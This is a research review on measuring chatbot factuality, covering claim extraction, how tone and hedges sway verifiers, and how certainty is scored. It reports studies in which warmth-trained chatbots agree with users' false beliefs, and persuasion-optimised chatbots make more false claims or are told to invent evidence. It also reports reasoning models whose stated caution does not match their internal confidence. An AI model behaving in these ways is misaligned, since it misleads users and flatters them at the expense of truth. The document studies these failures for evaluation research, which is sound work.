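Research on news summaries offers a comparison of overall ratings and unit-by-unit checks on the same texts. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, created a benchmark called RoSE. It uses a modified version of the Pyramid protocol, in which crowdworkers check machine summaries for "atomic content units" taken from human-written reference summaries. A summary's basic score is the share of the units it contains. Longer summaries have more room for units, so the researchers multiplied the score of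 any summary longer than the reference by a penalty,

e^((1 − L/R)/α),

where L is the number of words in the summary, R the number in the reference, and α a constant that sets how harsh the penalty is.

For 100 news articles, workers from the same pool also rated each summary from 12 systems as a whole, from 1 to 5, under three conditions: seeing only the summary, comparing it with the article, and comparing it with the reference summary. The table shows how closely the workers agreed (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and how the systems' average scores correlated with length and with the content-unit score.

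| Method | Agreement | Correlation with length | Correlation with content-unit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, summary alone | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Overall rating, with the article | 0.22 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
| Overall rating, with the reference summary | 0.27 | −0.55 | 0.76 |
| Content units, with length penalty | 0.76 | −0.30 | – |

Ratings by people who had the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings by people who did not. Having the article hardly changed which systems raters preferred, although their task was to judge how well a summary covered it. In a small follow-up with four annotators, a person's ratings with the article correlated more with their own ratings without it (0.40) than with other people's ratings with it (0.19). Personal preferences seem to have influenced the ratings, apparently including a preference for longer summaries.

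The table suggests that using a reference did more than splitting into content units to remove this bias and change the ranking of the systems. Once raters compared the summaries with the reference, their overall ratings also matched the content-unit scores well (0.76). Splitting did improve agreement between raters, from 0.27 to 0.76, even though both groups worked from the same reference summaries. Deciding whether a text contains one particular fact requires much less personal judgement than choosing a number from 1 to 5.

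The weak link between content units and length is also partly by design, because Liu and colleagues chose α to keep the scores from following length. Their published figures for the 12 systems imply a correlation of about 0.76 between length and the score before the penalty. Longer summaries usually contain more facts, so this correlation is not necessarily a bias.

Comparing GPT-3 with BART, an older and smaller model, avoids the problem of length because both models' summaries averaged 69.5 words. Raters who had the article scored GPT-3's summaries higher (3.76 versus 3.52), but those summaries contained fewer of the content units (27% versus 37%). Of the four systems compared, GPT-3 had the highest overall rating and the lowest share of content units.

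The raters may have preferred GPT-3's summaries for their style, or because GPT-3 picked different and perhaps better facts. Unlike GPT-3, BART had learned to summarise from examples of the same kind as the references, which the raters scored at only 2.94. RoSE shows that overall ratings and unit checks can rank the same systems in opposite orders, but not that style is the reason. Its units also measure coverage rather than truth, as in the Pyramid protocol.

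### Changing the wording but not the facts

*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest direct test of how tone affects verdicts on single claims. The researchers gave 11 open-weight models claims from scientific papers, each with a table or figure that either supported or refuted it. They had a language model reword the claims, for instance to correct the grammar, sound more cautious or convince reviewers. For other versions, they only inserted one word. Each model judged each version ten times, and the researchers used the share of "supported" verdicts to estimate the probability of support.

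Most of the rewording made little difference to accuracy. F1, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, changed significantly in only 5 of 77 comparisons, and in one of those it improved. But cautious wording raised the estimated support in all 11 models, by 2 to 6 percentage points for supported claims and by 2 to 9 points for refuted ones. Rewriting supported claims to convince reviewers lowered their estimated support in every model, though the drop was statistically significant in only six.

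This is the reverse of what Hosking and colleagues saw in people, who found fewer errors in assertive answers. Wu and colleagues' result may come from changes in meaning rather than tone. A typical cautious rewrite changed "46.6% of participants" to "approximately 46.6%", which is a weaker claim and easier to support, and they point out that a rational checker should accept weaker claims more readily. They had asked for rewrites that kept the meaning, but four researchers who checked a sample judged only 82% consistent with the original. The experiment is reassuring about fluency and polish, but it leaves open how a verifier should treat hedges. It also didn't test models judging whole answers.

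In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared judges that split an answer into claims and checked each against a reference answer with judges that assessed the answer as a whole. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting was at least as accurate as assessing the whole answer for all four judge models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right in 97.5% of cases when it split the answers and 94.5% when it assessed them as a whole.

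In a small side test with two of the judge models, Zhang added a sentence of stylistic filler to each answer. The verdict changed in 6 of 180 cases when the judge split the answer into claims and in 7 of 180 when it did not. This shows no advantage for splitting, but the test was weak. The filler was neither warm nor confident, and its wording made clear that it was filler. The instructions for the overall assessment also said to ignore style. When the judge split an answer, it checked the claims in the same step, so it could see the whole text, unlike FActScore's automatic verifier.

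Wording had more influence on older automatic checkers. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six tools that score how well a summary matches its source. Several gave higher scores when the researchers appended sentences with no content, and this often raised scores more than switching to a more factual model did. Some scores also changed more after harmless paraphrases than after corrections of real errors. GPT-4o-mini, prompted simply to rate consistency, was least affected by these tricks, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge over the source. These tools scored summaries, not lists of atomic claims, so the results do not carry over directly to FActScore, but they show that wording can affect a checker's scores even when it compares a text with a source.

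No published experiment seems to have kept the claims in an answer fixed, varied the tone, and compared claim-by-claim verdicts with overall ratings. Keeping the claims fixed is hard, but *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to consumer complaints, shows one way to do it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 compared each reworded complaint with the original and listed every factual difference. They were instructed to count a change in certainty as a factual difference, so "the bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" are different claims.

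By that standard, an experimenter could add compliments, sympathy and enthusiasm to an answer without changing its claims, but adding "probably" would change them. Assurances such as "I double-checked this" would need a separate rule. One group of people could then rate the flat and warm versions as wholes, while another checked them claim by claim. If warmth raised the overall ratings but didn't change the verdicts on the claims, that would be direct evidence that claim-by-claim checking separates what an answer says from how it says it, which FActScore's design only suggests.

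## Checking the claims of persuasive and warm chatbots

An experiment that keeps an answer's claims fixed can show whether tone affects a verdict, but not whether changing a chatbot's tone also changes its claims. Developers usually change tone by training the chatbot or giving it new instructions, and either may also change what it asserts. If a more persuasive or friendlier chatbot makes more false claims, removing the tone from its answers won't make them accurate. Two large studies measured accuracy as chatbots' manner changed, one by checking claims and the other by marking answers against a key.

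### Claims in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had British adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Across three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 positions, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

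GPT-4o then listed the 466,769 fact-checkable claims in the chatbot messages. The researchers told it to skip very obvious statements, to keep any date, country, source or qualification that affected a claim's meaning, and to word each claim so that a checker could assess it without the conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search received the claims one at a time and rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100, citing sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Like FActScore's automatic verifier, this checker did not see the stories or moral appeals around a claim, but it could search the web instead of a single encyclopedia.

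Two professional fact-checkers also reviewed 198 of the messages. The model's claim counts correlated with the average of theirs at 0.87, and its accuracy ratings at 0.84. The two professionals' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at only 0.67, so the model did well by comparison. But a correlation doesn't show whether a checker is too lenient or too strict overall. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study, so the validation is weaker evidence about the models that made more errors.

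### More persuasion, less accuracy

The checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the figure varied widely with the model and its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbots one of eight prompts, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to present facts and evidence. The facts prompt was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts prompt and 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

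The researchers also trained models to persuade. They fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Separately, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant received the one predicted to be most persuasive. The reward model did not separately reward accuracy.

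| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model, commercial models, second experiment | −0.1* | −1.2* |
| Reward model, commercial models, third experiment | +0.8 | −0.3* |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.3* | +4.9 |

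An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues write that methods that made the models more persuasive also "systematically decreased factual accuracy". The table supports a weaker conclusion. The largest gain in persuasion came with the largest loss of accuracy, but in the third experiment the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive without a clear loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning made the Llama models more accurate and no less persuasive.

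Participants agreed more strongly that they had learned a lot, by 3.3 points out of 100, after talking to a Llama model that used the reward model than after talking to one that did not. Yet a smaller share of that model's claims was accurate. Someone who chose between the two versions by asking users how much they had learned would have picked the less accurate one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. It was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. These conversations contained 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That implies nearly seven false claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about three times as many true claims. A falling precision score doesn't show that increase in true claims.

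### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned prompts at random, they can say that the facts prompt itself made chatbots more persuasive and, for some models, less accurate. It is harder to say whether the false claims helped to persuade anyone. The researchers compared the average change of opinion across all the conditions in each experiment. In the third, the best fit was

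change of opinion ≈ constant + 0.31 × (all claims) − 0.30 × (inaccurate claims).

Each extra accurate claim was therefore associated with a gain of 0.31 points, compared with only 0.01 for each extra inaccurate claim, so the errors look like a by-product of making many claims. But this is a correlation, and the conditions also differed in other ways, including which model was used.

The researchers tried to test the question directly by telling a Llama model to invent evidence whenever that would persuade better than the truth. This model was no more persuasive than the same model with the facts prompt. However, its share of accurate claims was only 2.5 points lower, so the test could hardly have detected an effect of lying.

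Later experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026) give better evidence about causes. They tested whether chatbots could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument reduced belief by 3.8 points. One that could present facts and counterarguments, but wasn't told to persuade, reduced it by 11.6. What the chatbot asserted mattered more than whether it was told to persuade, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning. A concise version made about a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of effect, so persuasion doesn't simply rise with each added claim.

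False claims may aid persuasion more when the conclusion is also false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that chatbots promoting conspiracy theories became much less persuasive when they were told to use only accurate information. They still had some effect, because a chatbot can also mislead by selecting and arranging true facts.

### Training chatbots to sound warm

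The most persuasive prompt in the political experiments deliberately changed the substance of the conversation by asking for more facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change only the manner. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more empathy, reassurance and informal language. The instructions, which appear in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included the requirement to "preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change". To check this, the researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. They then fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the warm replies, and human raters confirmed that the new models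 sounded warmer.

The original and warm models answered trivia questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, questions about conspiracy theories, and medical exam questions reworded as a user might ask them. GPT-4o marked each free-text answer as right or wrong against an answer key, without extracting claims. This method can miss a false remark beside a correct answer, but it penalises a reply that leaves out the correct answer.

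In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points in the article's abstract. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. In one example, someone asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

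The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals, or 12.1 points higher when the message also expressed emotion. In the article's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

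A developer who tested only plain questions would therefore underestimate the problem. Standard benchmarks might not reveal it at all, because the warm models scored about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model scored lower on general knowledge.

### Warmth or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be "cold", meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the large rise in the warm models' errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but this explained little of the rise, which averaged 7.4 points before adjusting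 for length and 7.0 points after.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a control trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and trained three models on both the original replies and warm rewrites. The table gives the share of correct answers on two of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

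| Test and model | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Trivia, Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Trivia, DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| Misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Misconceptions, Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Training made every model worse even when the tone stayed the same, and warm replies did no further harm on the misconceptions test. Shi and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests.

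This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and the training itself did so much damage that it could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. The Llama and Qwen models in their table are also small, while Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on larger ones. Shi and colleagues' misconceptions test was multiple-choice, which gives a model less room to soften an answer or agree with the user.

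Some of Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth plays a part. When they trained models on a smaller set of examples that matched the test tasks, warm replies hardly changed the scores on misconceptions but lowered the scores on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, by 9 to 23 points depending on the model. All three models scored better on that test when the tone varied by task, with warmth only for emotional support.

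Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the earlier study's warmth instructions as a prompt, without training, and its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. Damage from fine-tuning can't explain that drop, although exact-match scoring may reject some correct answers because of their wording. The same prompt raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score.

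*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern when models played characters. In 9 of 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, though playing a character often made a model less sycophantic than usual. Warmth can evidently lower accuracy, but the size and sometimes the direction of the effect depend on the model, the task and how the developer produces the warmth.

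It is also unclear which part of "warmth" causes the harm. The rewriting instructions included reassuring the user and "acknowledging and validating" their feelings. A model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate beliefs, so friendliness with less validation might do less harm.

### Why a neutral rewrite doesn't remove the errors

An evaluator who worries about tone could have a model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before anyone rates it. That would remove the sympathy from the flat-Earth reply but leave "The Earth is flat," because a faithful rewrite preserves what the answer asserts. Similarly, about 38% of the claims in a neutral version of what the March 2025 GPT-4o wrote under the facts prompt would still be inaccurate. Raters might even find the errors harder to doubt in sober prose. Arena's statistical correction for style doesn't check facts either.

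A source check rejects "The Earth is flat" whatever the answer's tone. Evaluators can use it without settling the dispute over whether fine-tuning a model to sound warm causes errors. Developers do need to settle that dispute if they want to prevent the errors. They have to compare models that differ only in how they were trained to sound, because a low score for one warm model doesn't show why its claims are false.

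A source check can still miss some sycophantic errors. If the user writes that the Earth is flat and the chatbot answers only "You're right, and I'm sorry you're having a hard day", the reply endorses a false belief without stating it. Hackenburg and colleagues' extractor processed the chatbot's messages one at a time, so it would probably have found nothing to check here. To catch the error, an extractor also needs the user's message and an instruction to extract any claim the chatbot agrees with.

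## What claim extraction does to hedges, praise and expressed feeling

An extractor also has to decide how to treat a chatbot's tentative statements. Suppose one chatbot writes of Marie Curie, "I think she died in 1936, but do check", and another writes, "She certainly died in 1936." Both are wrong, since she died in 1934, but the second answer is more likely to mislead because the first tells the reader to check.

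### Three ways to extract a hedged claim

Suppose each answer also contains the three true claims from the earlier example, about Warsaw and the two Nobel Prizes. The answers' factual precision then depends on how the extractor treats hedges.

| Extraction rule | Hedged answer | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hedge and check the rest | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Keep the hedge in the claim | 3/4 or 4/4, depending on the verifier | 3/4 |
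| Skip hedged statements | 3/3 | 3/4 |

Someone who regards stated certainty as style will want to remove the hedge. On this view, "I think" describes the speaker's confidence, which has no bearing on the year Curie died. Removing hedges also stops a model from raising its score by adding "probably" to everything. That could otherwise work, because the verifiers that Wu, Ho and colleagues tested were more likely to accept cautiously worded claims.

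The opposing view is that certainty is part of what a speaker asserts. If she died in another year, "she probably died in 1936" can still be a fair statement of weak evidence, but "she died in 1936" is wrong. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) proposes a test that supports this view. It requires entailment, which means that if the original text is true, every extracted claim must be true as well. "She probably died in 1936" does not entail "she died in 1936", so an extractor that removes the "probably" fails the test.

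Some hedges belong in the claim because they describe the world, not the speaker. "Approximately 46.6%" and "in some patients", for example, change what must be true for the claim to hold. Other hedges are ambiguous. "The drug may cause nausea" can mean that it makes some patients sick or that nobody knows whether it does. Three annotators compared claims with search results for *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), and one source of disagreement was a claim that said "can" where the evidence said "could".

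### What VeriScore and Claimify leave out

FActScore's extractor is designed to turn everything in a text into claims. So is SAFE, a later system that adapts FActScore's instructions and checks claims with Google Search. This works fairly well for biographies but poorly for text with opinions and personal remarks. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from such texts, and no search engine could confirm either claim.

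Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as its time and place. The extractor leaves out advice, fiction and subjective opinions. Given a student's account of a geometry test, SAFE listed claims such as "I've never been great at math", while VeriScore returned "No verifiable claims". VeriScore found about two claims per sentence in biographies but three per hundred sentences in creative stories.

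Three annotators compared the claims from VeriScore and SAFE for 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. This is a strong result for VeriScore, but the annotators were instructed to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which favoured VeriScore. The comparison also left out SAFE's last step, which discards claims it considers irrelevant. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which proposes a way to make long answers more accurate, still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

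A rule like VeriScore's should exclude most sincerity cues and expressions of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this". It should also exclude "I double-checked this", so the warm answer about Curie would keep its score of 3/4. The rule excludes that statement because a web search can't verify it, but the statement is still a factual claim, and a developer could check it against a log of the chatbot's searches.

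The definition of a verifiable claim doesn't cover certainty, so an extractor could turn "I think she died in 1936" into "She died in 1936." Smaller models may lose other qualifications too. Song and colleagues trained a cheaper extractor to imitate GPT-4 and found that it sometimes missed small words, which made its claims less specific.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, works in three stages. It first selects the verifiable part of each sentence, then resolves ambiguities, and finally splits the result into claims. Their examples show how the first stage treats hedges and opinions:

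- It dropped the sentence "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan" because "could" made it speculative.
- From a sentence about species threatened by logging and mining, it kept the threats but removed the warning that some "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts".
- From a sentence about an explosion that can spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removed "mind blowing" and kept the figure.

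Removing "mind blowing" separates manner from substance, as an evaluator would want. Dropping the sentence about transplantation is riskier, because readers may well act on speculation about medicine, and a chatbot could exaggerate a treatment's promise without affecting its precision as long as it wrote "could". Advice also goes unchecked, so the hedged answer about Curie gets no credit for its most useful words, "but do check", and a dangerous recommendation might not lower an answer's precision.

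In the second stage, Claimify discards a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, even if part of the sentence is clear. For example, they may disagree about whose opinion it expresses. One answer cited CNN for the view that solar power is among the best solutions to the climate crisis, and added that it could dominate the US electricity grid within ten years. The prediction could have been CNN's or the chatbot's, so Claimify extracted nothing.

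Metropolitansky and Larson compared extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. They divided each sentence into pieces of information, labelled each piece as verifiable or not, and checked whether the extracted claims included it.

| Extractor | Verifiable pieces captured | Unverifiable pieces kept out |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 87% | 26% |
| VeriScore | 56% | 97% |
| Claimify | 88% | 89% |

VeriScore kept out nearly all the opinion but also missed almost half of the verifiable information, so a model could make many false statements that never reach the verifier. Claimify appears to strike a better balance, but the comparison favours it. The comparison excludes sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous, so Claimify isn't penalised for discarding them. The labels also follow its designers' own idea of what is verifiable.

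### Praise for Chadwick Boseman

When an extractor keeps praise as a claim, the claim can be marked unsupported, as an example in FActScore shows. PerplexityAI wrote that the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman would "surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. It had copied the words from Wikipedia, yet the annotators labelled the claim Not-supported. Wikipedia was quoting Steve Rose, a writer for *The Guardian*, and PerplexityAI presented Rose's opinion as its own.

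Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and classed five as subjective, often because the system had copied opinions in this way. Another annotator might have accepted the praise as supported, since FActScore's rules were looser for subjective statements.

VeriScore or Claimify would probably drop the praise, so it wouldn't affect the score. That is better if precision is meant to measure only factual accuracy, since nobody can look up whether someone's achievements are heroic. But dropping the praise hides a fault in the biography, because readers can't tell that the judgement is a journalist's. If PerplexityAI had written that Rose praised Boseman in *The Guardian*, the sentence would have contained a fact that Wikipedia supports.

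Praise can also contain facts worth checking. In their guidelines for annotators, Metropolitansky and Larson cite a sentence that calls John, the CEO of Company X, a notable example of strong leadership. The verifiable part is that John is the CEO. An extractor that dropped the whole sentence as flattery would miss any error about his job.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

One way to preserve hedges is to forbid rewording. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* describes HallDetect, a checker whose extractor is told to copy claims exactly as written, even if they seem implausible or contradictory. This is meant to stop the extractor from silently correcting errors before the verifier sees them, but it should also carry words like "I think" and "certainly" through to the verifier.

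But the same instructions call for standalone sentences, and a reader can't tell from "she died in 1936" who died. HallDetect's developers report that their system's main weakness is pronouns separated from the names they refer to, which produce false contradictions. FActScore can work with "she" because it compares each claim with one person's Wikipedia page, but a checker that searches the web needs a name.

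Sometimes even a name is not enough. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a false claim that the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. A verifier that receives only her name may find evidence about another Ann Jansson and accept the claim. They therefore propose that a claim should meet two criteria:

- **Decontextuality** means that the claim has the same meaning by itself as it had in the answer.
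- **Minimality** means that, of all the versions that meet the first criterion, the extractor chooses the one that the largest number of documents would support.

"Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" meets both. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her too, but few reports about her would confirm all those details.

Details added during extraction can make a true claim fail. One extractor changed "The album was released in 2018" to "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If a source confirms the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, a strict verifier rejects the whole claim. To test for this, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote claims from ChatGPT's answers and generated articles that supported every fact in an answer except one of the added details. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported,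 compared with 3.9% under SAFE's more restrictive prompt. They checked these cases by hand and blamed unnecessary details for 72.5% of them with the simple prompt and 43.8% with SAFE's, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. Because the articles were written to expose the problem, these rates don't measure how often it happens in practice.

Leaving out context can also change a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that calls Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If an extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", the claim could pass on evidence about a man who designs buildings. They tested for such problems by checking each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extractor and the search engine.

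To fix this, they put anything the extractor infers in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". They also object that *Molecular Facts* relies on a model's own knowledge to decide which person a name refers to, which can introduce new errors. Brackets don't show what an extractor has removed, such as a hedge.

### Measuring how certain a model sounds

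A precision score can't fully represent hedges, whichever rule the extractor follows, but one can score the certainty of the wording separately. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, which distinguishes a model's internal certainty from its linguistic assertiveness. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and found only a weak relationship between how certain the model was and how certain its explanations sounded.

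Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied the idea to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They split the reasoning into steps and gave each step two scores from 0 to 1. Decisiveness, D, is how certain the wording sounds, and C is the model's internal confidence. The faithfulness of a step is

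F = 1 − |D − C|.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored decisiveness using examples based on human ratings. In its instructions, a sentence saying that someone was "probably" born in Épinal scores 0.689, and "The answer is 100" scores 1.0.

Gani and colleagues estimated internal confidence in three ways:

- **DeepConf** measures how strongly the model favours one next word over the alternatives.
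- **RCC** combines the probabilities of a step's words with the model's internal states. It gives the current step a weight of 0.4 and the running score from earlier steps a weight of 0.6.
- **Sampling consistency** restarts the model ten times from the same point and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

Suppose a step contains "probably", which counts as 0.69, and nine of the ten continuations agree with it. Its faithfulness is 1 − |0.69 − 0.90| = 0.79. This score does not depend on whether the step is true, so a model that had learned the wrong year for Curie's death and was internally sure of it would score higher for "She certainly died in 1936" than for "I think she died in 1936".

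### How well the scores work

To validate the judge, Gani and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.88 for 300 short answers containing phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain", a fairly easy test because the judge's instructions explain how to rank several such phrases. It was only 0.63 for 759 longer texts, which Ghafouri and colleagues had collected from sources such as Reddit and newspaper comments. But the people who rated those texts also disagreed with one another, and their individual scores correlated with the average at about 0.7.

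The judge's instructions give the maximum score for decisiveness even to a reply that avoids the question, such as "not enough information". They also score one example sentence with "likely" at 0.267 and one with "probably" at 0.689, although most readers would take the two words to mean nearly the same thing. The judge is good enough to compare averages over many texts, but its score for a single sentence could be well off.

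The measures of internal confidence are less certain still. In one legal example, the same reasoning had a decisiveness of 0.565, but its confidence was 0.676 with DeepConf, 0.726 with RCC and 0.880 with sampling consistency, so its faithfulness ranged from 0.87 down to 0.62. Across steps, decisiveness correlated with confidence at 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for sampling consistency. An evaluator who used only one of these measures could reach a conclusion that conflicts with the results from another.

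### Sounding cautious without being less confident

Gani and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, all older than today's leading ones. The two they studied in most detail had average faithfulness scores between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the test and the confidence measure. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 0.8 can score at least 0.9 by sounding 70% sure of everything.

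The models' tone changed with difficulty, but much less than their accuracy did. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 63% of questions correctly on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 6% on HLE, a set of expert-level questions. Its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68.

Training models to reason made them sound much less certain, but their confidence did not fall as much. The table compares ordinary and reasoning versions of two models on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge.

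| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | Confidence (DeepConf) | Faithfulness (RCC) | Faithfulness (DeepConf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The reasoning versions wrote more phrases expressing hesitation and self-correction. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect their internal uncertainty. Part of the drop may instead come from the scoring method, because the judge scores whole steps, including questions that a model asks itself. Its instructions give one pair of questions a score of 0.011. A model that asks "Is that right?" and then confirms its result will therefore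 look hesitant even if it never hedges a claim.

Prompts asking the models to be honest about their uncertainty tended to raise accuracy but left average faithfulness almost unchanged. One prompt told the models to express confidence based only on their own perception, and another added that they had precise awareness of their internal uncertainty.

Hedges in a model's reasoning are therefore weak evidence of its internal doubt. The scores cover only the reasoning, which may sound quite different from what the user reads, so they don't measure how well the model's final answers express uncertainty.

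### Stated certainty beside precision

For final answers, an evaluator could combine both kinds of measurement claim by claim. Gani and colleagues describe an earlier method, MetaFaith, that extracts the factual assertions in a response and scores how decisive each one is. A fact-checker could likewise score each claim in its original wording, then remove expressions of the speaker's confidence and send the bare claim to the verifier. The verifier would judge "Marie Curie died in 1936" without "I think" or "certainly" attached, and the evaluator would still have a record of how sure each chatbot had sounded.

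That record makes it possible to penalise a confident error more than a hesitant one. A standard way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

penalty = (stated certainty − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose that readers take "I think" to mean 70% sure and "certainly" to mean 100% sure. The hedged claim about Curie then gets a penalty of 0.49 and the certain one a penalty of 1, although both lower precision by the same amount.

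The Brier score also discourages a model from hedging everything, because a true claim gets a penalty of 0.09 if hedged and none if stated with certainty. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the average penalty is 0.05 if it always sounds certain and 0.11 if it always says "I think". For one that is right 60% of the time, hedging lowers the average penalty from 0.40 to 0.25. Unlike faithfulness, the Brier score doesn't require access to a model's internal confidence, but it does require a probability for each hedge. Ghafouri and colleagues note that individuals interpret hedges differently, although averages over many people are fairly consistent.

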